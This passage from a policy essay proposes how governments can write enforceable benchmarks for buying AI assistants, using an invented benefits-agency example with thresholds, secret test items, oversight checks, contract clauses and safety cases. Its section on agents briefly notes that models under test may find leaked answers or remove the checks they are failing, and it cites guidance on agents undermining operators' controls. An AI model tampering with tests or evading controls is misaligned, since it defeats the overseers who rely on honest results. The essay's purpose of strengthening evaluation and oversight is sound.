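The agency's own policies affect how severe a failure is. A claimant who is given the wrong appeal deadline can lose her chance to appeal, which would make the mistake at least a serious failure. If the agency promises to accept late appeals whenever the assistant gave the wrong date, the same mistake becomes recoverable. An agency that cannot find a safer product may therefore be able to reduce the harm from the product's mistakes by changing its own policies.

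People who know the subject should assign the levels, because AI models may judge severity differently. Scale tested roughly 30 models on the 600 questions in DualChem, the chemistry benchmark mentioned at the start. According to FedScoop, the models' severity ratings differed significantly from the experts'. The agency should also assign the levels before testing begins. Otherwise, a vendor whose assistant disclosed an address could argue afterwards that the disclosure was minor.

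The standard also has to define the system under test in enough detail for a buyer to confirm that the delivered system is the one tested. The model's name is not enough. The international network warns that hosting companies can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example if one has compressed it or limits how much text it can read. The vendor should therefore state the model version, host, settings, instructions, data sources and tools, and which safeguards were switched on. Otherwise, a vendor could pass the test with strict filters and then deliver a cheaper configuration without them.

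### Test items

Testers should draw items in proportion to the use profile, but include extra items for rare and dangerous requests and adjust the results to account for them. They also need to separate the items used to tune prompts and settings from those used for the final result. The international network suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, although a very large collection needs a smaller share for tuning.

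Those proportions suit a researcher who wants to find out what a model can do, but not a buyer who needs evidence about rare failures. If the agency had 2,000 items and kept a quarter for the final test, a product that passed all 500 would have an upper bound of about 0.6% on its failure rate. Passing all 2,000 would lower that bound to 0.15%. The agency should therefore give vendors only a few practice items, let them tune their own products, and require them to stop tuning before the final test. If the agency's testers did the tuning, they would measure a product that the vendor had not offered.

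The final test items should be kept secret from vendors, with some reserved for later retests. If the standard does not require any secret items, vendors can train their assistants to pass the test without making them safer. Testers can also add canary strings, unique sequences of characters that help them check whether a model has seen the test material in training. These strings offer limited protection, because someone may copy the questions without them.

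### Scoring and the number of runs

A program should first score whatever it can verify, such as the state of a dummy record, and clerks or an AI judge should score the rest. The international network warns that automation can draw evaluators towards what is easy to score automatically, so a standard should require them to justify automatic scoring for each harm. Otherwise, an agency might check whether the assistant formats a date correctly but not whether the date is right.

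When testers use an AI judge, the report should give the judge's version, instructions, and rates of missed failures and false alarms. NFHA found that manual checks were essential in its housing evaluation, because automated scoring had missed invented content and faulty prompt templates. It also warned that a provider may withdraw the judge model, leaving the evaluation unable to run. The agency could prepare by saving several hundred replies that clerks have scored. A replacement judge would have to match the clerks' scores before the agency could compare new results with old ones.

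The number of items and runs should depend on severity. The standard should set a minimum number of different items at each severity level and count repeated runs of the same item separately, for the reasons explained in the section on what a passed test shows.

A standard also has to specify how to combine results from repeated runs of the same test. Suppose an assistant correctly handles a request for a claimant's address in four runs out of five and discloses the address in the other. The item passes if testers score the best run or the majority, scores 80% if they take the average, and fails if they take the worst run. For serious and irreversible harms, the assistant should have to pass every run, because the harm to a real claimant depends on the single response it gives.

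### Thresholds

A threshold should start from the number of people whom the government is prepared to see harmed:

threshold = tolerable failures a year / relevant requests a year

If the government tolerates 50 unauthorised changes a year among 50,000 requests, the threshold is 0.1%. If it tolerates one disclosed address every two years among 1,000 attempts a year, the threshold is 0.05%. If the use profile is wrong and there are really 10,000 attempts a year, the threshold would have to be 0.005%, and the test would need about ten times as many items.

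The standard should require the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be at or below the threshold. If it used only the observed rate, a vendor could pass the address test with ten trials and no failures.

Some limits are too low to test. NIST's 2025 outline for a broader standard on AI testing notes that some properties may be testable in theory but not in practice. Verifying a limit of one disclosure in a million attempts would take about three million trials without a failure. In that case, the agency would do better to stop the assistant from reading addresses at all.

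### Human oversight

Contracts often promise that a person will stay in control but leave the details to the vendor. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose that buyers specify when a person must confirm an action, how staff can override or suspend the system, where uncertain cases go, and which staff have which powers. Each of these can become a mandatory requirement, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition the buyer checks before accepting delivery. They base these proposals on earlier research and leave practical trials to future work.

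An acceptance test should also measure whether the oversight works. If clerks have to approve every change to a record, the agency could plant 100 wrong changes among the genuine ones and count how many the clerks catch. If they catch 60, an assistant that proposes unauthorised changes in 0.25% of requests would complete them in 0.1%. Checking 50,000 requests a year at two minutes each would take 1,667 hours, nearly a full-time job. Without such a test, the agency might rely on clerks who have too little time to read what they approve.

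The report should state whether a result applies to the assistant alone or to the assistant together with a clerk. Researchers at Princeton University recommended the same distinction to NIST.

### Extra requirements for agents

Agents need a contained test environment because they take actions as well as answer questions. For the benefits assistant, this would be a copy of the records system with dummy claimants, no connection to real payments and no internet access, unless the product needs it. Without containment, an agent that fails a test could redirect someone's rent money. The agent could also tamper with the test. Besides finding leaked answers, as described earlier, models may, according to the international network, remove the checks they are failing.

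In 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for when AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, testers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour and confirm containment before the agents resume work. The guidance is for developers of the most advanced models, but a benefits agency could use the same three steps.

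Containment can make a test less realistic. The copy has to use the same software, permissions and file layout as the live system, or the agency will be testing the assistant under different conditions from those in which it will be used.

Testers also need a log of every action the assistant took, including each file it opened, each tool it used, each change it made, and whose authority it relied on. An assistant might open ten strangers' files before it finds the right one and updates it correctly. A tester who checked only the final state of the database would count this as a success and miss ten breaches of privacy.

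The log should continue after purchase so that the agency can investigate complaints. Because it will then contain real claimants' data, the standard should limit who can read it and how long the agency keeps it. Common rules for such logs are still at an early stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how its log-management guidance should cover AI, including evidence for investigations.

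### Reporting, retesting and revision

A common report format lets an official compare two bids without asking each vendor what it counted. The report should give the number of trials and failures at each severity level, the upper bounds, the configuration, the settings and the harms the test did not cover. It should also include results for each item, which the agency needs for paired comparisons between bidders.

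The report has to include every final run. A product whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing. If its vendor can repeat the test ten times with new items and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The international network recommends labelling each run's log as debugging, development or final, which makes selective reporting harder to hide.

Claims should stay close to the evidence. An official can check the claim that "the assistant made three unauthorised changes in 9,200 trials with dummy records", but not the claim that "the assistant is safe". NIST similarly warned people not to read too much into early results from its own AI Technology Evaluation, which came from a small number of datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS.

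Auditors should have access to full transcripts, because average scores can hide the reasons for failure. Publishing the transcripts would reveal the held-back test items, so the agency could publish the scores and a few retired examples, and keep the rest for auditors.

The standard should contain a basic list of changes that require a retest, such as a new model or a new tool, and let each agency add its own. Without this list, a vendor could cite a test that its system passed two versions ago.

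The benchmark itself will also change, because someone has to correct faulty items, retire leaked ones and add new types of fraud. The international network recommends three-part version numbers that separate design changes from additions and small corrections. All bidders in one competition should take the same version. If an item proves faulty halfway through, the agency should remove it for everyone and check that enough items remain. After a design change, testers should run the old and new versions on the same product so that officials can still compare results over time.

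### What agencies can share

A tax office and a benefits agency can share a method even though their assistants do different work.

| Common to all purchases | Set for each kind of use |
|---|---|
| Format of the use profile | Numbers of requests and users |
| Severity scale | Failures at each level |
| Rules for sampling and secrecy | Test items and correct answers |
| Scoring rules and checks on AI judges | Expertise that human graders need |
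| Upper-bound calculation | Thresholds |
| Test environment and log format | Dummy records, tools and permissions |
| Report format and basic retest triggers | Extra retest triggers |

The common severity scale matters most for comparison. If "serious" means the same thing in both offices, a finance ministry can see that one assistant causes serious harm ten times as often as the other, even though the failures differ. Offices could also share some test items. For example, an impostor's story about a lost phone would work in almost any office that checks people's identity.

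NIST's TEVV-Athlon Framework gives organisations more freedom to build their own evaluations. Corporate Compliance Insights argues in a commentary on the framework that organisations should not aim to show that a system has "passed", because a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence. This is a fair warning about vague passes, but an agency still has to accept or reject a product, and a limit that it publishes in advance is easier to challenge than an unexplained decision. The result should therefore list exactly which limits the assistant met.

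### Who may set a threshold?

Statistics can show whether an assistant is likely to make more than 50 unauthorised changes a year, but not whether 50 is acceptable. That depends on who bears the harm, what the service would be like without the assistant, and how much the public would pay to make it safer.

Vendors know their products best, but they gain from loose limits. Testing bodies such as NIST understand measurement but have no mandate to decide how much harm claimants should bear. Agency officials know the service, though they may be under pressure to cut waiting times or may have already announced a launch date. A legislature has the best claim to decide, but it is too slow to revise hundreds of figures.

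The most defensible arrangement divides the decision. A central body could propose a maximum failure rate for each severity level and broad class of use, after hearing from claimants, clerks and vendors. An elected minister would approve these limits and publish them with the number of people likely to be harmed each year. Agencies could then set stricter limits but not looser ones. Testers would advise on which limits they can verify. Aviation already links limits to severity. Princeton University researchers told NIST that aircraft systems have to meet reliability targets for specific categories of consequence before they enter service.

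A minister might refuse to sign a document that tolerates 50 wrongful changes to people's benefits, because newspapers could easily quote it. Without the document, the assistant would still have a failure rate, but a procurement officer or the vendor would in effect decide whether that rate was acceptable.

One possible benchmark is the clerks' current error rate. If they make unauthorised changes in 0.15% of requests, a limit of 0.1% for the assistant would be an improvement. But the assistant's mistakes may affect more people. A careless clerk affects the people on one caseload, while a fraudster who discovers a trick that fools the assistant can use it against thousands of claimants.

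A single average can also hide unfairness. Suppose one tenth of requests come from people who write in a minority language, and the assistant makes unauthorised changes in 0.5% of those requests and about 0.06% of the others. It would meet the 0.1% limit overall while failing minority-language speakers roughly nine times as often as other users. NFHA wants evaluators to report results separately for legally protected groups. For serious and irreversible harms, the minister should also decide how large a gap between groups is tolerable, although measuring the gap precisely takes many more trials.

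### A specification for the benefits assistant

The specification below is invented, like the rest of the example. It would fit on a single page of a solicitation.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Use profile | 600,000 questions about rules, 50,000 requests to change a record and 1,000 attempts to obtain an address each year |
| System under test | The exact product on offer. The vendor lists its model, host, instructions, filters, memory, data and tools |
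| Items | 20,800 held-back items for the limits below, each run once. Vendors get 200 practice items |
| Scoring | A program checks dummy records and searches replies for dummy addresses. Clerks read all 2,100 answers about rules, and any reply that an AI judge flags as a hint about an address |
| Oversight | The assistant passes unfamiliar requests to a clerk, with at most 38 misses in 500 extra items. Any supervisor can stop all changes to records |
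| Environment | A copy of the records system, with no link to live payments or the internet, and a log of every action |
| Report | Failures by severity level, language and relationship to the claimant, with upper bounds and all final runs |
| Retesting | After any event on the agency's list of retest triggers |
| Benchmark version | 1.0.0 for every bidder |

These are the limits for each severity level:

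| Severity level and failure | Threshold | Trials | Failures allowed | Yearly failures at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Muddled reply or needless refusal | 5% | 2,100 | 88 | 30,000 |
| 2. Wrong answer about a rule | 1% | The same 2,100 | 13 | 6,000 |
| 3. Unauthorised change to a record | 0.1% | 9,200 | 4 | 50 |
| 4. Address given to someone with no right to it | 0.05% | 9,500 | 1 | One every two years |

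A product at any of these thresholds would have at most a 5% chance of passing that part of the test. The agency allows one disclosed address because a zero-failure rule often rejects good products.

Clerks would need 70 hours per vendor to read the answers about rules. Programs could score nearly all the other trials, but someone would still have to write the items. Software could generate many of them by combining different claimants, relationships, types of authority and wording, provided the variations differ enough to count as separate trials. A full specification would also need items for the other 349,000 conversations a year, such as those about payment dates.

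Suppose two vendors bid and an agency compares them on average accuracy alone. It might require 95% and choose the vendor with the higher score. The accuracy figures below are weighted by how often each kind of request occurs.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 failures in 2,100 trials | 42 | 84 | 88 |
| Level 2 failures in 2,100 trials | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| Level 3 failures in 9,200 trials | 23 | 3 | 4 |
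| Level 4 failures in 9,500 trials | 57 | 0 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 97.8% | 95.8% | |
| Result under the specification | Fails | Passes | |

Vendor A would win on accuracy but fail at both upper severity levels. Its test results imply about 125 unauthorised changes and six disclosed addresses a year. Together these make up less than 1% of its expected failures, so they barely affect the average.

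Vendor B's assistant would give about 12,000 more muddled replies or needless refusals a year than Vendor A's, which would annoy claimants and create work for clerks. The agency could ask Vendor A to fix its product before the bidding closes. If clerks had to approve every change and caught 60% of the wrong ones, unauthorised changes would fall to about 50 a year, but the disclosures would continue. Vendor A could prevent most of the disclosures by removing the assistant's access to addresses. The modified assistant would be a new system under test, so the agency would have to run the test again.

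## What would make a benchmark enforceable?

Suppose the benefits agency signs a three-year contract with Vendor B, whose assistant made three unauthorised changes in 9,200 trials and so met the 0.1% limit. Five months later, the vendor replaces the underlying model. The agency repeats the test with new items and finds 19 unauthorised changes, which implies about 100 a year instead of the 50 the government was prepared to tolerate. Whether the agency can act on this result depends on its legal role in the purchase.

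### Four legal roles

| Role of the result | Who can invoke it | What the vendor can contest | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of eligibility | The agency, to exclude a bidder. A rival, to challenge an award to a product that had not passed | That the test demands more than the agency needs, or that the agency applied it unequally | The published limits and a result for the exact product on offer |
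| Factor in the award | The agency, to give points. A losing bidder, to challenge the scoring | That the agency departed from its published criteria | Every bidder's results on the same items, and a record of the scoring |
| Acceptance test | The agency's contracting officer, to refuse delivery or withhold payment | That the test differed from the one in the contract, or that the agency's own data caused the failure | A test of the delivered system, with its configuration and logs |
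| Continuing condition of payment or renewal | The contracting officer, during the contract or when it ends | That the failure was due to chance, that the agency caused it, or that there was no opportunity to fix it | A retest under the same protocol, and a record of who changed what |

The details differ between legal systems. In the United States, a bidder can protest to a federal court or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. A vendor with a contract normally takes a dispute first to the contracting officer, then to an appeals board or a court.

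The first two roles don't help the agency in month five. They determined who won the contract, and Vendor B won it with a genuine pass. An ordinary acceptance test doesn't help either, because acceptance under US contracts is generally final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes. The new model is not a hidden defect in the system the agency accepted.

The agency could have avoided this problem by treating every update as a new delivery. It could then have refused the new model after 19 failures and kept the old one, and claimants would never have used the faulty version.

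If the update is already in service, the agency needs a continuing condition. Such a condition is easiest to enforce at renewal, because an agency usually has no duty to renew and the vendor has little to contest. But 31 months of the contract remain, and at the new rate the assistant would make about 270 unauthorised changes in that time. A condition attached to monthly payments would take effect much sooner.

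### Passing a product and penalising a vendor

The agency should not use the same cut-off to admit a product and to penalize its vendor. To win the contract, the vendor has to show that its product's failure rate is below 0.1%, so the specification allows only four failures in 9,200 trials. An assistant with half the permitted failure rate would still fail more than four times in about half of retests. If each of those results cost the vendor money, it would challenge the penalty or charge more to cover the risk.

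When a US agency terminates a contract for default, it has to be able to prove the default. For this limit, the contract could therefore state two cut-offs:

| Unauthorised changes in 9,200 trials | What the agency can conclude | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The rate is probably below 0.1% | Normal payment |
| 5 to 14 | The evidence does not settle it | Clerks approve every change while the agency runs more trials |
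| 15 or more | The rate is probably above 0.1% | The vendor restores the old version, pays for the retest and loses part of its fee |

If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of a result in the top row would be just under 5%, and the same is true of the bottom row. If the update had raised the true rate to 0.2%, twice the permitted rate, the agency would have about an 80% chance of finding at least 15 failures. Vendor B's 19 failures are enough for a penalty.

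Termination should remain available if the vendor can't fix the problem, but it is a poor first step. The agency would have to find another way to handle about 83,000 conversations a month, and the vendor knows this. Switching off the system's ability to change records and withholding part of the fee is a more believable threat, because the agency can do it the same day and keep answering claimants' questions.

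### What the agency needs besides a clause

The agency must be able to test the version that claimants use, with the same instructions, filters and permissions. It also needs the vendor to keep every released version until any dispute is over. Otherwise, Vendor B could replace the model again in month six, and nobody could check whether the 19 failures were real.

The vendor has to report changes early enough for the agency to test them before release. Failure to give notice should carry its own penalty, because a missing notice is much easier to prove than a rise in the failure rate.

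FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has enforced a similarly simple duty, requiring providers to answer its messages. It introduced the duty after warnings about an emergency security directive in 2025 failed to reach providers with badly maintained inboxes, and it began to test providers every quarter. In July 2026, after a six-month grace period, 652 services responded and ten did not, despite four follow-up emails. FedRAMP (2026) named the ten publicly and told their providers to submit a plan by 4 August or lose their certification the next day. Its public marketplace now has an "In Remediation" status for such services, according to FedRAMP's list of changes. The duty is clear and easy to test, and breaching it has a stated consequence, although answering an email is no evidence of good security.

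#### Independent testers

Vendor B might claim that the agency's dummy records caused the failures. A second test by an independent laboratory can settle the dispute if both sides have agreed beforehand to accept the result. Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that audits help buyers by giving them third-party checks of vendors' claims. But Royall points out in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025) that AI lacks the independent laboratories and certification that governments rely on for products such as water treatment chemicals.

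Governments would have to accredit such laboratories. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes how a NIST programme accredits laboratories for security testing. A laboratory applies and pays a fee, undergoes an on-site assessment, takes a proficiency test and corrects any deficiencies. The programme reviews each laboratory every year. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent but does not guarantee its results.

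For AI, a proficiency test could use an assistant with a planted fault that causes unauthorised changes in 0.5% of trials. A laboratory that runs 9,200 trials should find these changes in about 46 of them. If it reports only five, it is not ready to run tests that determine whether a vendor gets paid.

Vendors should not choose the laboratory that tests their systems, because they have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Cloud providers hire their own assessors under FedRAMP, and GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that some providers complained of inconsistency among assessors. A central body could instead collect the testing fee and assign the laboratory.

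Finally, someone at the agency has to understand the report. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, highlights a UN finding that buyers have little time to question vendors' claims about AI. He also cites the UK's National Audit Office, which found too few people with digital commercial skills in government. Without such staff, an agency may treat five failures as proof of a breach, or overlook 19 because average accuracy is still high.

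### Three precedents

Governments have made technical tests a condition of purchase before. The three schemes below all concern security.

| | FIPS 140 | Common Criteria in the US, as of 2006 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data | Security products such as firewalls, and other products with security features | Cloud services |
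| What it fixed | One set of requirements for every module | A common way to state and check a product's security claims | Duplicate reviews, because agencies can reuse one assessment |
| Who tests | Accredited private laboratories | Accredited private laboratories | Private assessors |
| Who approves | NIST and its Canadian partner | A government validation body | A sponsoring agency or a joint board, as of 2024 |
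| What happens on failure | Agencies may not rely on the module | The vendor fixes the flaw or removes the feature from the evaluation | The provider corrects the problem, or does not get approval |

#### FIPS 140

This scheme has the clearest legal effect. If a US agency has to encrypt data, it must use a validated module, and NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted by any other module as if it were plain text. Agencies must stop using a module if its validation is revoked. A buyer can look the module up on a list instead of having to interpret a score.

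Getting onto the list is slow. The vendor contracts with a laboratory, which tests the module and recommends it for validation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, NIST then collects any fee and makes a first check, and the module waits for reviewers. The reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which may have to run more tests before the final review. A normal validation lasts five years.

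ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the process can easily cost over $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. One reason is a shortage of reviewers. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing firm, put the programme's staff at about 15 and reported 236 modules in process, with only seven validations in August and September. By July 2026, 285 modules were under review and another 234 were in laboratories, according to FedRAMP.

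The delays have weakened the rule. In 2024, NIST issued interim certificates that last two years and rest on a less rigorous review, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains. Certificates under an older version of the standard were due to lose their active status after 21 September 2026, while many replacements were still in the queue. FedRAMP lets cloud providers in this position switch to an already approved module, keep the old one or adopt the new one early, but they must track either of the last two choices as an open vulnerability. An AI benchmark with a strict legal effect and too few testers would probably need similar exceptions.

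#### Common Criteria

A product on the US Common Criteria list had met claims that its own vendor wrote in a document called a security target. If the laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the vendor could drop that feature from the evaluation. Agencies could write their own requirements in a protection profile, but a product could enter evaluation without one. Under such a scheme, Vendor A could have left the disclosure of addresses out of its claims and obtained a certificate for everything else.

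The evaluations did find faults. Officials told GAO that each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and 15 of the 18 agencies that answered said they had benefited. But ten agencies reported that listed products were not the latest versions, and seven could not find products they needed. A Cisco director told Nextgov (*GAO*, 2006) that certification commonly took 10 to 18 months and that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved.

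The number of products in evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in early 2006, while the programme lost about ten validators in one year, and new ones took one to two years to train. GAO also found that nobody had measured whether the programme worked, partly because confidentiality agreements between vendors and laboratories kept the test findings private. These figures are 20 years old, but a new AI scheme could easily go unmeasured too. It should require laboratories to report how many serious failures they find and how many the vendors fix.

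#### FedRAMP

The cloud programme lets agencies use one another's work. By April 2023 it had approved 300 services, and the 24 largest agencies had used those approvals 1,478 times, an average of nearly five times per service. Eight providers gave GAO estimates of their costs, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Most agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000. These figures are only a rough guide because the providers and agencies counted different things.

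By mid-2024, FedRAMP had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years, more than 75 were waiting, and approval took over a year on average (FedRAMP, 2025). GSA (2025) says that less paperwork and more automation cut this to about five weeks. FedRAMP had cleared the old backlog by September 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025). Long delays are therefore avoidable, although these are the programme's own accounts and do not show whether faster reviews miss more problems.

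FedRAMP also shows that agencies may ignore a legal requirement if nobody checks. Agencies had to use approved services, but nine told the White House budget office in 2023 that they were using unapproved ones. GAO had recommended in 2019 that the office monitor agencies more closely, and the office had not fully implemented that recommendation by 2024.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

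AI products change much faster than these schemes can certify them. If Vendor B updates its assistant every month, an 18-month FIPS-style process would approve a version 18 updates old. Even FedRAMP's five weeks would be too slow. A workable scheme would therefore reserve full laboratory tests for major changes, perhaps under a change plan like those for medical devices. Common Criteria allowed vendors to have only their changes checked, but that is risky for language models because a small edit can have a large effect.

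A certificate also covers less of what matters for the benefits assistant than for an encryption module. The module does much the same job in a tax office as in a hospital, but the assistant depends on the agency's own rules, files and permissions, so a central certificate could not replace the agency's acceptance test.

Tuning to the test is also a bigger problem for AI than for encryption modules. A company that builds a module to meet published requirements usually ends up with a better one, but an AI vendor can pass by training on the test items, and the temptation grows with the value of a pass. A central body should therefore hold the items and give the laboratory a fresh set for each test.

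Some tuning to the test is welcome. If vendors improve how their assistants check authority because they lose money for unauthorised changes, claimants benefit. But vendors will put less effort into preventing any harm the test leaves out, because failures there cost them nothing.

### Small suppliers and large developers

A costly test favours large companies, which can spread the cost over many contracts. Even FedRAMP's lowest reported provider cost, $300,000, would take up 60% of the revenue from a $500,000 contract. *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the Foundation for American Innovation's comment on GSA's draft AI clause, warned that one government-only baseline would probably reduce the number of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices. The think tank wants a short set of rules on matters such as privacy and incident reporting, with other requirements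 tailored to each order.

This is a good argument against applying the full specification to every AI product, but a weaker one against testing systems that can stop someone's income. A tool that suggests headings for internal memos does not need to be tested with 9,500 attempts to extract an address. Governments could pay for a small vendor's first test and charge for repeats, which would keep the market open without encouraging vendors to keep submitting weak products. A behavioural test might also cost less than FedRAMP, because cloud providers spent some of that money rebuilding their infrastructure.

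The agency may have less power over the company that built the model. If Vendor B only configures another company's model, a penalty hurts Vendor B but may not affect the developer. Changing vendors may not help, because the next one could use the same model. Tomei and colleagues warn that shared model services can spread one failure across whole industries. If only three developers offer a suitable model and all three fail the benchmark, the agency has to lower its standard, restrict what the assistant can do or go without it.

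The agency can reduce this dependence before it signs by requiring the vendor to secure access to the old model for as long as a retest takes, and to show that the product also works with a second developer's model. The product would need a separate test with that second model. Both requirements add cost, and a developer with many private customers may still refuse to keep an old version for one agency.

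### Should cities buy together?

Pooled buying would give small agencies more influence. Royall led a team at the City of San Antonio that ran nearly 30 technology pilots over seven years. Some image or data classifiers trained on distant, closed campuses often failed on the city's streets. When the team added requirements for responsible AI to its purchases, it found that one city lacked the market power to make them work.

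Her solution is cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy through one competitively awarded contract. American cities and states already buy everything from staplers to cloud services this way. The contract would include common benchmarks, and a vendor that passed them could sell to every member. This could also help small vendors, which would not have to prove themselves to each city separately. The GovAI Coalition has begun looking for suitable AI products and drafting shared contract terms.

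The savings could be large. Suppose a test costs $300,000 and a city's contract is worth $200,000. No city would pay for that test alone, but 50 cities could share it for $6,000 each. However, Royall bases her plan on her own experience and offers no evidence that pooled benchmarks have made AI products safer.

The argument against an early mandate is that it can lock in immature methods. If 50 cities require a test with faulty items or an unreliable AI judge, they will all reject good products or buy bad ones at once. Vendors will have spent money on passing the test and may resist changes to it. The Foundation for American Innovation points to a federal scheme that required software companies to attest to secure practices. The government narrowed the scheme, postponed it and withdrew it in favour of checks tailored by each agency. The foundation opposes a heavy baseline, so it naturally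 chose examples of failure, but the FIPS queue is further evidence that a mandate can create more work than its staff can handle.

Waiting for mature methods also has drawbacks, because agencies are buying these systems now. The best compromise is to mandate the most reliable tests first. A program can check whether a dummy record was changed without authorization, so cities could already penalize that failure. They could publish scores for the tone or completeness of replies, without penalties, until judges agree more closely. The contract should also give every benchmark version an expiry date, so that the parties have to decide whether to keep it.

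### Does a standard take decisions away from the public?

Sanchez-Graells raises a more basic objection in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity*. He doubts that standards can deal adequately with open-ended qualities such as fairness or even accuracy, because the risks of a complex AI system depend on its use. He contrasts this with toys for schools, where a laboratory can establish whether a paint is safe for toys without knowing which toy it will go on.

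He also argues that buyers should not have to act as "(mini) AI safety institutes", because they lack the skills and have no mandate to regulate. If governments leave the task to them, large companies can supply standards and assurance methods that suit their own interests. Technical committees heavily influenced by industry may then settle public questions, such as which harms count. He does not think auditors would solve the problem, because buyers would then have to judge the audit's trustworthiness instead of the product's.

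The objection is strong against a certificate that declares an assistant "fair" or "safe", because much of the disagreement about those words is political and a committee could hide it inside a scoring rule. The objection is weaker for narrow failures that a tester can count, such as unauthorised changes to bank details.

A public decision on thresholds also addresses only part of his concern. If a minister sets the maximum rate of unauthorised changes but a committee of vendors decides that needless refusals don't count, the committee has made an important choice about claimants' lives. The list of harms therefore needs the same public approval as the limits. Claimants' representatives should be involved, and the reasons for leaving out any harm should be recorded.

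Sanchez-Graells wants governments to slow their adoption of AI, create public bodies that oversee and certify standards, and have outsiders check projects throughout their life. Such a body could block a dangerous purchase even if the buyer wanted to go ahead, which a contract clause cannot do. But it would still need to find out how often the benefits assistant changes the wrong record. A benchmark could measure this, and the public body could then decide whether the agency may use the product.

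## When should a buyer ask for evidence other than a benchmark?

Even a well-written, correctly scored and legally binding benchmark can be the wrong main evidence for an open-ended system. Suppose the benefits agency's older files use the code "S" for a suspended claim, while newer files use it for a claimant who has separated from a partner. Clerks know this so well that nobody has written it down. The assistant misreads the code and tells separated claimants that their payments have stopped. A benchmark shared with other agencies would not catch this error, because no other agency has those files.

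*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can assess an AI model's safety apart from its prompts, data sources, tools and users. A test that agencies share has to leave out many of these details.

If 50 agencies buy based on one benchmark, vendors will work on the failures it measures, and all 50 may end up with systems that share the same failures that it doesn't measure. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the consultant Larry Marks (2026) writes that NIST warns about this kind of problem in its draft framework for AI evaluation. He adds from his own career that organisations can become very good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk.

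These are good reasons not to rely on a benchmark alone. But an agency still has to reject bad products and choose between good ones, and any replacement has to help with that. The main candidates are safety cases, assessments built for one organisation, and staged deployment.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers already write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear power. Each one consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. The vendor of the benefits assistant might write:

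| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant never gives a claimant's address to someone with no right to it |
| Argument | The assistant cannot disclose an address that it cannot read |
| Evidence | A record of the assistant's permissions, and a check of 500 dummy files in which it could read no addresses |

For a harm too rare to test, a vendor's argument that its system avoids the harm can be better evidence than a benchmark result, and the vendor could produce it in a day. A careful reader can also find gaps in the argument. For example, an argument about privacy might overlook that claimants sometimes type their address into the conversation, and that the assistant may store it in its memory. The agency could then ask the vendor to prove that the memory deletes addresses.

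Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 publications, most of them about AI, and drew up reusable templates for safety cases. They also describe four patterns for problems that often arise with AI:

| Pattern | When it applies | What the vendor has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Testers keep finding new abilities and risks | The system is safe within stated limits, and the vendor has explained and fixed the hazards found so far |
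| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody can say what the right answer is | The new process is no worse than the old one |
| Continuous evolution | The system keeps changing | The system is still acceptably safe after the latest update |
| Threshold comparator | Several limits apply and may conflict | The system meets the limits, and the vendor justifies which ones take priority |

#### An AI system that evaluates tenders

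The paper applies the marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replaced one of them. It received the bid and the scoring rules but was not trained on past decisions, because that could have made it agree with officials for the wrong reasons.

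There is no official list of correct scores, so the safety case claims only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Pairs of human reviewers and pairs made up of a human and the AI assessed 200 synthetic bids. The average inconsistency rate was 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the human-AI pairs. Both rates were below the safety case's 5% limit, and the paper concludes that the AI can safely replace one reviewer.

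That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If each bid counts as either consistent or inconsistent, the 95% margin on the difference is about 3.3 percentage points either way, so we cannot tell from the trial which process is more consistent. Even five inconsistent bids out of 200 would give an upper bound of 5.2%, just above the limit. The paper reports 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. That may be correct if the researchers scored many separate criteria per bid, but the paper does not give enough detail to check.

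The case study also applies its 5% limit to the new process's own inconsistency rate, although the marginal-risk pattern calls for a limit on the difference between the old and new processes. If the same 5% limit applied to the difference, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and the vendor could still describe the new process as no worse.

More importantly, agreement does not prove fairness. A human and an AI could agree perfectly because both favour bids written in fluent official language. Once the AI is in use, the remaining official also sees its assessment and might simply copy it, which would raise agreement. The researchers also measured fairness, but inconsistency is the only result they report as a number. An agency that read the claim without checking the evidence might believe the trial had established all three qualities.

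#### What safety cases cost, and how vendors can game them

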